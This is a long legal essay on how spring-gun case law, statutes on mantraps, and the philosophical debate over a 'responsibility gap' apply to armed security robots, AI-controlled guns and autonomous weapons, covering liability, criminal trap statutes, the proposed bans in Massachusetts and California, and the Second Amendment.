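In *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922), a case about poisoned water, Justice Holmes compared someone who sets a spring gun to someone who had "held the gun and fired it." The company had torn down a chemical plant on the edge of Iola, Kansas, leaving an open cellar full of water that looked clean but contained sulphuric acid. Two brothers, aged eight and eleven, went into the water and died. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company, although it assumed that the company knew about the poison. Three justices dissented.

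Holmes reasoned that a landowner may usually assume that people will obey the law and stay away, but that someone who sets a spring gun expects a trespasser. His remark about spring guns was a contrast and did not decide the case, but it explains why the setter is in a worse position than the company. Both knew of a deadly danger on their land, but the setter had also arranged for it to strike a person.

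A person who sets a spring gun forms his intention in advance. On the majority's view in *Katko*, the Brineys' liability rested entirely on what they did on 11 June 1967, five weeks before the gun fired. They meant to shoot only if somebody opened the bedroom door, but a guard who lies in wait has a conditional intention too.

The person who sets the device is also responsible even if he does not know who its victim will be. A man who fires into a crowd cannot excuse himself by saying he had nothing against the person he hit, and the Brineys likewise aimed at whoever opened the door.

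In most of these cases the victim's own movement fired the gun. In *Grant v. Hass* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1903), the trial judge's jury instructions described Hass setting off the gun when his foot struck a wire in a melon patch. They also referred to Grant's plan that any trespasser would do this. The shooting was not Hass's own act, because his step carried out Grant's plan.

Being absent does not excuse the person who set the device either. In *Harry Palmer vs. Miles F. Gordon* (1899), an earlier case in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, Holmes wrote that the setter may be "in the same position as if he had been personally present". Absence can even weaken the setter's defence, as it did in South Carolina, where it defeated Green's plea of self-defence.

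### An owner who meant only to frighten

Justice Larson, who dissented in *Katko*, wanted a jury to decide what the Brineys had intended. They had testified that they set the gun low so that it could not kill anyone, and Edward said he had expected the door to absorb more of the shot. Larson thought Katko should lose if the jury believed the Brineys had meant only to frighten an intruder or "sting him a bit". He would still have allowed a claim for carelessness, but Katko's lawyers had not made one.

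Larson's distinction makes sense for some devices. Suppose an owner wires a door to a gun loaded with a blank, and a thief runs from the bang and breaks his ankle. The owner did not shoot him, and it seems fair to ask only whether the owner was careless. At the other extreme, an owner who aims a loaded shotgun at an intruder's legs means to wound him, and would be liable under both Larson's rule and the majority's.

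The two rules give different results when the owner hopes to frighten people with a device that is likely to maim them. The device is just as deadly whatever the owner hopes. The Georgia decision *Wilder v. Gardner*, which Moore quotes, described traps so dangerous that they "imply a disregard of consequences or a willingness to inflict injury."

*Palmer v. Gordon* is a useful test because Gordon meant no harm. Some boys had trespassed in a restaurant kitchen, and Gordon spilled water on the hot stove to frighten them away. The water flew off and hit their legs. Holmes upheld the jury's verdict against Gordon because Gordon had acted with the boys in mind and the jury could find that the danger was obvious enough. Holmes wrote that a trespasser is not *caput lupinum*, an outlaw whom anyone may kill like a wolf.

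Larson could accept that result, since he kept liability for carelessness. But wiring a loaded shotgun to the door it points at is far more obviously dangerous than spilling water on a stove. His rule would also make a victim's case depend on what the setter intended. The setter is usually the main witness to that, and has a strong reason to say he meant no harm.

A security robot might keep better evidence of its owner's intent. If he had selected a "warning shots only" setting, the log would record that choice, which could help him against a claim for punitive damages or a charge of assault. He should still have to pay for the injury if a bullet bounced off concrete into someone's leg, because firing live rounds near people is likely to injure them seriously.

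### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn break the traditional link between people and the machines they use. His argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its behaviour sufficiently.
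3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that experiments with ways of walking. It learns that galloping uses less battery power, then gallops into a small child and injures him. Matthias adds that some systems learn by trial and error, so making mistakes is part of how they work, and not every mistake can be a programming fault. He thinks society will not give up such machines and will have to face the responsibility gap.

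If the first premise requires control over the particular harm, the spring-gun cases contradict it. The Brineys could not control their gun on the night it fired or predict who would open the door or when, but they were liable because they had controlled the earlier choice to put a loaded gun there. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He calls that a different point, but it is close to the reason courts held people liable for setting spring guns.

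Matthias could reply that the Brineys knew exactly what their gun would do, though not whom it would hit, whereas the toy dog's maker did not foresee that it would gallop. How much this matters depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The dog's maker could have foreseen that a toy moving around a flat by itself might run into a child. Someone who arms a robot can foresee that it may shoot the wrong person, even if he cannot foresee which error will cause this.

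The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), carried the problem into war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. A just war, he argued, requires that somebody be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He considered three candidates and rejected them all:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. In any case, the more autonomous the system is, the less they control its choices.
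- **The commanding officer** ordered the aircraft into action but did not choose the target. Punishing the officer for the machine's choice becomes unfair at some point.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible unless we can punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable weapon has.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. His argument does not cover spring guns, because he accepts that if something with little or no autonomy contributes to harm, any responsibility belongs to the person who put it there. He also accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. The disagreement is over whether it is still fair to hold the officer responsible once the weapon chooses its own targets.

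Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests that whoever deploys a weapon is often responsible for what it does. A commander who sends children into battle does not fully control them, and they are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do. Yet most of us would blame the commander for the killings that follow, and his lack of control makes his decision to send them worse. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that it may well bomb prisoners is in a similar position.

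Sparrow's argument is stronger if the weapon has passed every test and worked well for years. In that case the officer took a small and reasonable risk, and it would be unfair to call them a murderer. But even if the officer should not be blamed or punished, it does not follow that the dead soldiers' families should bear the loss. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

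Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that people in the military chain of command can share responsibility, so no single person has to bear all of it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle and calls an assumption behind Sparrow's argument incoherent.

### Where the comparison with spring guns weakens

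The married couple who set the gun in *Katko* had a common plan, so the jury did not have to divide the blame between them. A robot's camera, classifier, gun mount and monitoring service, however, may come from four companies that never discussed the building it guards. Each company can argue that its part was safe until someone else connected it to the others.

A spring gun also stays as its setter left it. If the manufacturer updates a robot's software after the owner has tested it, the robot may behave differently. Arming a machine that other people could alter counts against the owner, but he did not choose the alteration.

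Criminal law is harder to apply than tort law. Courts convicted people who set spring guns, such as Pierce and Barr, because jurors could infer recklessness or a wish to kill, and the English offence of setting a spring gun also requires intent. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a commander or programmer who causes an unlawful attack in war is criminally responsible only if they acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness. Prosecutors will struggle to prove any of these if the machine misread a sensor or learned something unexpected.

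### Liability without fault

In 2015 such difficulties became part of the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, argued that neither criminal nor civil courts could deal with them adequately. Commanders answer for crimes they should have stopped their subordinates from committing, but a robot has no intentions and so commits no crime. Legal immunity would usually prevent victims from suing the United States military over combat, or a contractor that built a weapon to the government's specifications. Victims who overcame that immunity would still have to prove a defect in very complicated software.

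California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since dealt with some of these problems for civilian products. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It puts the defendant in much the same position as the owner of a spring gun, who cannot blame the gun. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was more at fault.

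The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further and treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that anybody was careless. The preamble to the directive also addresses Matthias's second premise, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. It adds that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

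The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting it into national law. The directive will let courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which eases one of the problems Human Rights Watch described.

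Product liability law fits malfunctions better than deliberate choices. A robot that shoots a thief because its owner told it to shoot thieves may have no defect. The spring-gun rule covers that case, since it makes the owner liable for what he set the machine to do.

A legislature could also make whoever deploys an armed robot strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, notes that the law often imposes strict liability for dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. If liability depends on carelessness, a careful owner pays nothing for an accident, even if he had no good reason to use the robot. Strict liability gives him a reason to consider whether he needs the robot at all. It would do little for victims if the owner had no money, unless the law also required insurance.

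### War torts

Crootof's main proposal is that international law should recognise "war torts", for which states would pay. War crimes, she notes, require intentional or reckless conduct. An autonomous submarine might sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted that way, and international criminal law would then have no one to convict. She draws on domestic law, which deals with serious accidents through torts as well as crimes. Under her proposal, a state would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by the autonomous weapons it fields. It could reduce what it owed by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

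Crootof treats autonomous weapons as different in kind from spring guns. Landmines and trip-wire sentry guns respond to preset triggers, she writes, while an autonomous weapon gathers information and calculates what to do. She sees the resulting unpredictability as a reason to make the state pay for accidents, because tracing an accident to one person's carelessness would be nearly impossible, and only the state can decide how often to use the weapon and how well to secure it.

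In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the aircraft was not a threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states may be more willing to pay if doing so does not label them as criminals.

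The same case supports Human Rights Watch's objection that compensation without fault is not accountability. The families waited eight years for the settlement, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. A rich state might treat such payments as an ordinary cost of war. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a state's payment would not protect a reckless commander from prosecution.

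Enforcement would also be difficult. When Crootof wrote, China, France, Russia and the United States did not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, so she suggested a special tribunal with independent officials who could sue on victims' behalf. In a second article with the same title, Crootof (2022) extended the proposal to lawful attacks that harm civilians, whether or not they involve autonomous weapons.

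War torts would not fill every gap Human Rights Watch identified. The American immunities it described concern domestic lawsuits, and the California statute leaves a defendant's other defences in place. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) draws attention to another route, administrative accountability, which can include an armed force's own investigations and discipline.

### A delivery driver shot after a software update

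Suppose a warehouse owner buys an armed guard robot. Whether he may lawfully keep it is a separate question. An installer maps the yard and sets the robot to fire only after closing time and only at people holding guns. The manufacturer later sends an update meant to help it recognise small pistols. The next evening, a delivery driver arrives after closing time. The robot mistakes his hand-held scanner for a pistol and shoots him in the thigh.

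**The owner.** The driver has a strong claim if courts treat the robot as they treated spring guns. The owner set a machine to shoot people, and the driver threatened nobody. The tort rule in § 85 would not excuse even a reasonable mistake. The owner will say that the update caused the shooting and that he could not have foreseen it. But he armed a machine he knew might misidentify people, and late deliveries are common at warehouses. In California he could not argue that the robot acted by itself, though he could argue that the manufacturer was partly at fault.

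His defence is much better if he had set the robot only to sound an alarm and the update switched the gun on, because he never chose to have the robot shoot anyone. The driver would then have to show that he was careless, for example by leaving live ammunition in a machine he did not want to fire.

**The installer.** If the installer tested the robot properly and had no further duties, the driver will find it hard to show that the installer's work caused the shooting. The driver has a stronger claim if the installer overlooked late deliveries or had promised to check updates before they ran. An installer that sells the robot under its own name also counts as a manufacturer under the European directive, as DataGuidance explains.

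If the robot reached the European market after 8 December 2026, a driver claiming against the manufacturer must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his wound. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because it kept control of the software. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the manufacturer also generally loses the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and it cannot limit its liability by contract. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older robot under the new rules.

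The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* indicates that the manufacturer and a branded installer, if both are liable, can be jointly and severally liable. The driver could then collect the full sum from either company and leave the two to settle their shares. Under the directive, he can claim for his medical bills and lost income, but not for the scanner if he used it only for work. His employer cannot claim at all under the directive, which compensates only human beings.

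A prosecutor would have more trouble than the driver, but could build a case if the owner had ignored earlier false alarms, or if the manufacturer had released the update knowing that it mistook scanners for pistols. If everyone took reasonable care, the prosecutor may have nobody to charge unless setting up such a robot is itself a crime.

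## Armed robots and automatic guns on private property

Some statutes make it a crime to set up a device likely to maim or kill, even if it never does. Legislators wrote most of them with tripwires and steel traps in mind, so the statutes do not always clearly cover a gun controlled by a camera and software. More recently, lawmakers in several American states have proposed banning armed robots altogether.

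### What owners can buy or build

Most security robots carry no weapon. Steven Meyerowitz's *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* applied *Katko* to security robots and described one that Turing and Segway Robotics had introduced a few months earlier. The robot patrolled by itself, recognised objects, sent alerts and recorded evidence. In a demonstration video, two security robots roll up to a hooded man looking through windows. He runs away and a drone flies after him.

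Owners of unarmed security robots face more ordinary legal claims, because there is no shot for a person to approve. In 2016 a Knightscope K5, a patrol robot weighing about 300 pounds, knocked over a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. A court would probably treat that like an accident with a floor-cleaning machine and ask whether someone had been careless or the robot was defective.

A security camera that fires automatically resembles a spring gun. In 2024 the Slovenian company OZ-IT advertised PaintCam, a home-security camera that recognises faces and fires paintballs or tear-gas pellets at strangers. The company's publicity showed it warning an intruder and then firing by itself. The owner decides beforehand whom the camera should recognise and when to arm it, but nobody approves the shot in that mode.

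Hobbyists have built automatic turrets for years, mostly ones that fire paintballs or toy darts. An engineer who posted videos under the name STS 3D fixed a rifle to a motorised mount and connected it to one of OpenAI's models. He told the model aloud that he was under attack from the front left and front right and asked it to respond. The model converted his words into movements of the mount, and the gun fired. He chose when the gun started firing and roughly where it aimed, but he did not approve each shot.

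OpenAI cut off his access in January 2025 because its rules forbid using its models to develop weapons. That decision enforced a contract and applied only to his use of OpenAI's models. He still had the rifle and the mount, and other engineers can do the same job with a model they download and run at home.

Robot makers also rely on contracts. A spokesperson for Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, said its terms of sale forbid customers from arming its robots, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In 2022 the company and several competitors, including Agility Robotics and Unitree, publicly pledged not to arm their own machines. But other people sell robots fitted with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*.

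Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Texas, keeps small drones inside schools. If a school reports a gunman, the company's pilots in a distant control room fly the drones at him and can ram him or use a pepper irritant. A pilot decides on each use of force.

None of these products is a lethal gun that picks out intruders and fires by itself. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, the lawyer John Frank Weaver (2022) expects consumers to get something like it, because military technology often reaches the civilian market. He predicts home security systems that use AI to identify threats before using force, and drones that protect people while they travel.

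### Is an AI-controlled gun an "engine"?

Parliament's ban on spring guns survives in section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which also covers man-traps and any "other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm. Prosecutors rarely use it, but courts have considered what counts as an engine in two appeals.

In *R v Munks* (1964), a man ran wires from a kitchen light to a French window to keep his wife out of the house. Anyone who opened the window from outside and touched the hanging wire while the light switch was on would get a severe shock. Prosecutors had in effect conceded that spring guns and man-traps were both mechanical, so the judges took "other engine" to mean another mechanical contrivance. They held that two wires carrying a current did not qualify.

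Nigel Cockburn relied on *Munks* more than forty years later. In a shed on his land he had hung a heavy steel object with about 20 four-inch nails welded into it, and wired it to the door. In July 2006 an army officer who was lawfully investigating the property pushed the door open. He had put an arm across his face, so the nails hit his forearm as they swung down. Cockburn's lawyer argued that gravity alone had moved the object, so it was not a machine.

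The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *R v Cockburn* (2008). It thought the prosecutors in *Munks* had probably conceded too much, and it refused to replace Parliament's word "engine" with "mechanical contrivance". It said judges should look pragmatically at the whole object and how people set it off. It also had no doubt that a deep pit containing potentially lethal spikes would be a man-trap, even though nothing in it moves.

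An AI-controlled rifle on a motorised mount would almost certainly be an engine under both decisions, because the gun and the mount are mechanical even if software sends the signal to fire. The owner of a device that delivers only an electric shock might still be able to rely on *Munks*.

The rifle owner's better argument is that section 31 does not protect the victim. The section refers to harm to "a trespasser or other person coming in contact therewith", and the judges in *Cockburn* described a spring gun as one that fires when somebody's contact trips a string or other trigger. A man detected by a camera thirty metres away has not touched anything, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

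A prosecutor could reply that Parliament wanted to protect anyone who came within reach of the device, and that in 1827 a device could detect people only by touch. *Cockburn* supports that reply, because the judges read section 31 in light of its purpose and saw every reason not to read it narrowly. But the officer had pushed the door, so the judges did not have to decide whether someone across a yard from a device could come into contact with it.

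Prosecutors would find intent easier to prove under section 31 than on a charge of wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm. The jury had acquitted Cockburn of that charge, and he complained that his conviction under section 31 was illogical. The judges disagreed, because section 31 requires "a much less stringent intent". The defendant need only have recognised the risk of death or grievous bodily harm. An owner who loaded live rounds but hoped only to frighten people would therefore have little defence. Someone who buys a warehouse and knowingly leaves the previous owner's armed robot running is treated as having set it himself.

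Section 31 keeps the 1827 exemption for houses at night. A householder could therefore leave an AI-controlled gun in the hall overnight without breaking this section, though he would still have to comply with Britain's strict gun laws and could face a homicide charge if it killed someone. Lansdowne's argument that a family would know where its own guns stood is weaker for a robot that moves around the house.

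A remote-controlled gun probably falls outside section 31, because it fires only when its operator decides to. The operator would have to justify each shot as if he had been holding the gun.

### Trap laws in Canada and the United States

Canada's trap law is wider. Section 247 of its Criminal Code prohibits setting a "trap, device or other thing" that is likely to cause death or bodily harm, with intent to cause either, even if the setter has no particular victim in mind. The section does not require contact or machinery and does not exempt traps set in houses at night, so it would easily cover an AI-controlled gun. It might also cover a camera that fires irritant pellets, since bodily harm can be much less serious than grievous bodily harm.

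California's old law on trap guns, in its Fish and Game Code, is much narrower. It bans loaded firearms connected to a string or other contrivance that fires them on contact. That definition fits Don Ceballos's pistol, but it would cover a rifle that fires when software recognises a human shape only if a court treated walking past a camera as contact.

The Model Penal Code creates no separate offence of setting a trap. Section 3.06(5) instead tells an owner charged with, say, assault when he can plead that his device was protecting property. Deadly devices never qualify. For a milder device he must meet two conditions:

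- Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as he believes them to be.
- Either owners customarily use such a device for that purpose, or he takes reasonable care to make it known to probable intruders.

The owner of a paint-firing camera could not rely on custom, because few people guard their houses that way. He would have to give notice, perhaps with a sign at the gate and a spoken warning from the camera. Whether the camera was a reasonable choice would depend on what he was protecting and how he had set it. Firing paint at a man forcing a back door at night is easier to defend than firing it at a child fetching a ball.

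He might still fail the first requirement, because the code also excludes any device that its owner knows creates a substantial risk of serious injury. A paintball can blind someone it hits in the eye, and a camera that identifies people by their faces works best when they are looking straight at it. If he has read a warning about eye injuries and still lets the device fire at head height, a prosecutor can argue that he knew the risk was substantial.

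The code has no legal force until a state adopts it. Texas adopted a version that omits the condition about custom and notice. Under section 9.44 of the Texas Penal Code, using the device must be reasonable given what the owner reasonably believed when he installed it. That test could help an owner whose robot became dangerous only after a later software update.

Texas law still allows an owner to kill a thief at night in some circumstances, as it did when Hass stepped on a wire in Grant's melon patch. But the section on devices does not extend that privilege to deadly devices. This is stricter than the "were he present" rule, because an owner may be entitled to shoot a thief in person and still have no defence if he leaves a machine to do it.

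### Bills that ban arming a robot

Congress has banned armed drones but not armed ground robots. Under the Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act of 2018, nobody may operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorisation. *"Gunba Control": The Constitutionality of Semi-Autonomous Robotic Weapons* (Szymanski, 2021) gives the maximum civil fine as $25,000 per violation. The Act borrows another statute's definition of a dangerous weapon, which covers things that can readily cause death or serious injury. The ban therefore covers a drone with a pistol but perhaps not one with pepper spray.

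Massachusetts House bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), has advanced furthest of the state bills. It would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Weapons include chemical irritants and kinetic projectiles as well as firearms and explosives. A first offender would serve at least eighteen months and could get five years. The bill would also punish anyone who uses a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person. Any individual could sue for damages resulting from a violation.

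The drafters exempted the armed forces, their contractors and some police uses, and let the attorney general grant waivers for certain research, education and entertainment. They included no exemption for people defending themselves or their homes.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and the one opponent did not speak on it. Young reports in *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill* that lawmakers had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, cited two cases, neither of which involved guarding property: a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to bomb a pride parade.

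The Senate moved more slowly, and on 16 July 2026 the bill was still with its Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*. The Senate's own version, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), was also there at the end of June. Mintz suggested that senators might instead add the ban to a large economic development bill. They had tried this in July 2024, when they adopted a similar ban as an amendment, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*.

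The Massachusetts Senate passed the 2026 economic development bill on 23 July, and its *2025–2026 Session in Review Highlights* (2026) listed the bill in August as still in final deliberations. The deadline for such bills used to be the end of July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules let legislators hold later formal sessions to vote on bills that the two chambers are negotiating in a conference committee. The new rules give the larger bill more time but do not help a separate bill that never leaves a Senate committee.

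California's legislature passed a milder ban, AB 2681, in 2024. Boston Dynamics sponsored the bill, and the Assembly approved it 71 to 0. It did not cover mere possession, and it treated violations as infractions with fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Surcharges would have raised the maximum to about $20,500, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Weapons* (2024). The committee's analyst wondered whether such fines were appropriate for an offence for which the accused has no right to a lawyer or a jury.

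Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz, he objected that it would stop police from using robots in ways that might do good, so his veto is weak evidence on whether householders should have armed robots. Legislators tried again with SB 93 in January 2025, but a committee held the bill that May and it lapsed in February 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Weapons* (2025) shows.

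New York's proposed Responsible Robotics Act would carry penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Popular Science reports that it would cover both remote-controlled and autonomous machines and would prohibit civilians from using a robot to restrain anyone.

### Banning the weapon or judging the shot

The judges in *Bird* and *Katko* decided, after someone had been hurt, whether the owner had been entitled to use so much force. Section 31 lets prosecutors act before anyone is hurt, but they must show that the owner recognised the risk of death or grievous bodily harm. Under H.5444, prosecutors would only have to show that the owner knowingly did something the bill prohibits, such as possessing a robot with a weapon on it. It would not matter whom he meant to shoot, or whether the robot ever shot anyone.

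This method avoids Burke's objection about luck, as Parliament's 1827 ban did, because an owner commits the offence when he arms the robot, regardless of who later walks through the door.

The ban's drawback is that it applies to people whom spring-gun law would not punish. Suppose a woman at work sees through her robot's camera that a man with a knife is approaching her daughter. She orders him to stop, he keeps going, and she uses the robot to shoot him. She has identified him, judged the threat and given a warning, and Burke and Brickell objected that a spring gun could not do these things. The shot would probably be lawful, but under H.5444 she could still go to prison for possessing the robot. The ban would also prevent people from mounting pepper spray on a robot, even if they may legally carry it by hand.

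The ban on restraint also goes further than Brickell, who was inclined to tolerate traps that merely held a trespasser. In Massachusetts, an owner whose robot pinned a burglar against a wall could spend up to two and a half years in jail.

The ban in H.5444 may be too narrow, because the bill defines a robotic device as one "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight". A patrol robot clearly qualifies. A turret bolted to a wall might, since it swivels, although a court could decide that "movement" means travelling from place to place. A rifle fixed in one position and aimed at a bedroom door probably does not qualify, even if a camera and software fire it. The bill would leave that device, which differs from the Brineys' shotgun mainly in its trigger, to the older law.

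The sponsors' reasons explain some of these results. Akilah Weber, who wrote the California bill, argued that images of armed robots in the streets would damage the goals of robotics companies, whose machines are supposed to help people. Boston Dynamics has a commercial interest in that argument. Protecting public trust in robots is a respectable reason for a ban, but it differs from the concern of the spring-gun judges, which was what an owner may do to a trespasser.

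The bans can also cover harmless machines. The committee's analyst pointed to BattleBots, a competition in which people build remote-controlled robots that fight each other, sometimes with flamethrowers. The Massachusetts drafters addressed this by allowing waivers for entertainment.

The table shows how these laws would probably apply to three devices. "No" means only that the text of that law does not forbid the device. The owner might still be guilty of assault or homicide if it hurt or killed someone.

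| Legal text | Gun that fires by itself | Gun whose operator approves each shot | Device that fires irritants by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, section 31 | Probably forbidden, except in a dwelling at night; "contact" is open to argument | Probably no | No, unless likely to cause grievous bodily harm |
| Canada, section 247 | Forbidden if the owner intends harm | Doubtful, since it harms nobody until the operator fires | Possibly forbidden |
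| California's trap-gun law | Probably no, if it fires without contact | No | No |
| Model Penal Code | No defence based on protecting property | Depends mainly on whether the operator could lawfully shoot | Defence available if reasonable, and either customary or made known |
| 2018 federal act | Forbidden on a drone without authorisation | Forbidden on a drone without authorisation | Forbidden on a drone only if it can readily cause death or serious injury |
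| Massachusetts H.5444, if enacted | Forbidden if the gun is part of a "robotic device" | The same | The same |

The table shows that the trap laws mostly distinguish between a gun that fires by itself and one whose operator approves each shot, while the newer bans treat them alike.

### The case for a constitutional right to a home-defence robot

American bans on armed robots may conflict with the Second Amendment, which protects the people's right to "keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The right covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones.

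Steven Szymanski, a lawyer in the United States Army, asks whether that right extends to robots. He imagines Marion, a 76-year-old who lives alone. One night an intruder breaks in. Marion locks his bedroom door and calls the police, who are at least eight minutes away. His "Gunba", which looks like a robotic vacuum cleaner and contains a 9 mm pistol, drives up to the intruder and sends video to Marion's phone. Marion sees a stranger with a knife, fears for his life and presses a button, and the robot kills the intruder.

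The Gunba is remote-controlled. It can detect an intruder by itself and raise the alarm, but the owner has to enter a code before it will fire. Szymanski deliberately leaves autonomous weapons aside. He argues that courts would probably strike down a ban on the Gunba, for three main reasons:

1. The pistol inside is an ordinary one that many Americans own, so a court could find that it is in common use even though the robot carrying it is new.
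2. The Gunba works only inside one house, where the right to self-defence is strongest.
3. Its safeguards reduce the danger to others. It switches itself off if someone removes it from the house, and the manufacturer could disable it during a police raid.

Szymanski also thinks such robots could save lives. Some people are too frail or frightened to handle a gun, and those who can handle one often miss. In a study of more than 130 shootings by Dallas police, officers hit their target only 35% of the time. A parent working at night could use the robot to protect children asleep at home.

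He expects courts to uphold bans on armed drones and armed robot dogs because both work outdoors. A missed shot could hit a neighbour, a passer-by could steal a machine whose battery had run out, and people who met a robot dog in the street could not tell whether it was about to shoot them.

Szymanski's case is weakest on common use. A court that looks at the robot as a whole would find that people don't commonly own one. A legislature that bans armed robots before companies sell them can then defend the ban on the ground that they are rare. Szymanski admits this and says the Gunba's chances might depend on whether manufacturers or legislators act first.

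His example also shows how a robot can weaken a claim of self-defence. Marion is behind a locked door when he fires, and he never uses the robot's loudspeaker. A man who meets an intruder with a knife in his hallway has no time to talk, but Marion could have ordered the intruder out and waited to see what he did. Many states presume that someone who breaks into an occupied home is dangerous, so Marion would probably be acquitted. Without that presumption, a jury could reasonably ask why he had to shoot so soon.

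A right to own the robot would not include a right to shoot whomever it finds. Szymanski accepts this, and says that buyers should learn about *Katko* because they could be liable for shooting an intruder in an empty house. Video would not remove the risk of mistakes either. He cites a study that found at least 47 cases between 2015 and 2018 in which Americans shot friends, relatives, roommates or emergency responders they mistook for intruders.

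Weaver proposes that courts identify the essential principle behind the right and then ask how it applies to autonomous weapons. If the principle is self-defence, a machine that protects a sleeping family seems to serve it about as well as a pistol in a drawer. Szymanski discusses an earlier article in which Dan Terzian compared an armed robot to a hired bodyguard. Szymanski expects governments to reply that a bodyguard has a licence, training and his own judgment, while a remote-controlled robot dog only does what its operator wants. An autonomous robot would make its own classifications, so its owner could deny that it only does what its operator wants. He would still have to persuade a court that the robot's classifications could adequately replace the guard's judgment.

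### What *Bruen* changes

Szymanski wrote when most federal courts tested gun laws in two steps. They first asked whether a law burdened the right to bear arms, and if it did, they weighed the burden against the government's reasons. He predicted that the drone and robot-dog bans would survive the second step if courts reached it, because courts would examine them less strictly than a ban that applied inside the home.

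In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court abolished that second step. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The Court also held that the right to carry a handgun for self-defence extends outside the home.

Both changes make bans on outdoor robots harder to defend than Szymanski thought. A government can no longer defend a ban just by showing that an armed drone endangers the neighbours and that owners have other ways to protect themselves. The federal drone ban is also weak historical evidence, since it dates from 2018. But *Bruen* did not remove the exception for dangerous and unusual weapons, so the dispute over common use remains.

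Governments have some historical support for banning guns that fire by themselves. In 1771 New Jersey's colonial legislature imposed a fine for setting a gun to go off with a string or other contrivance. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that a modern gun law does not need an exact historical match if it is consistent with the principles behind older laws. A ban on autonomous guns could meet that test, since a camera and software trigger the gun as the string did.

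Opponents of a ban can cite *Gray v. Combs* and *State v. Moore*, in which nineteenth-century judges allowed some spring guns against burglars. So the history supports a ban more clearly for a gun that guards a barn than for one that guards an occupied bedroom.

Spring-gun laws are a poor precedent for restricting remote-controlled guns, because legislators wrote them for weapons that nobody aimed. A government would have to find another tradition or persuade the court that the whole robot is dangerous and unusual. Showing that the robot is new would not be enough. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Supreme Court set aside a decision upholding a ban on stun guns, partly because the state court had relied on their not existing when the Second Amendment was adopted. A law limited to guns that fire without a human decision would therefore be easier to defend than H.5444, which also covers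 guns whose operators approve every shot.

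## Police robots, prison fences and border devices

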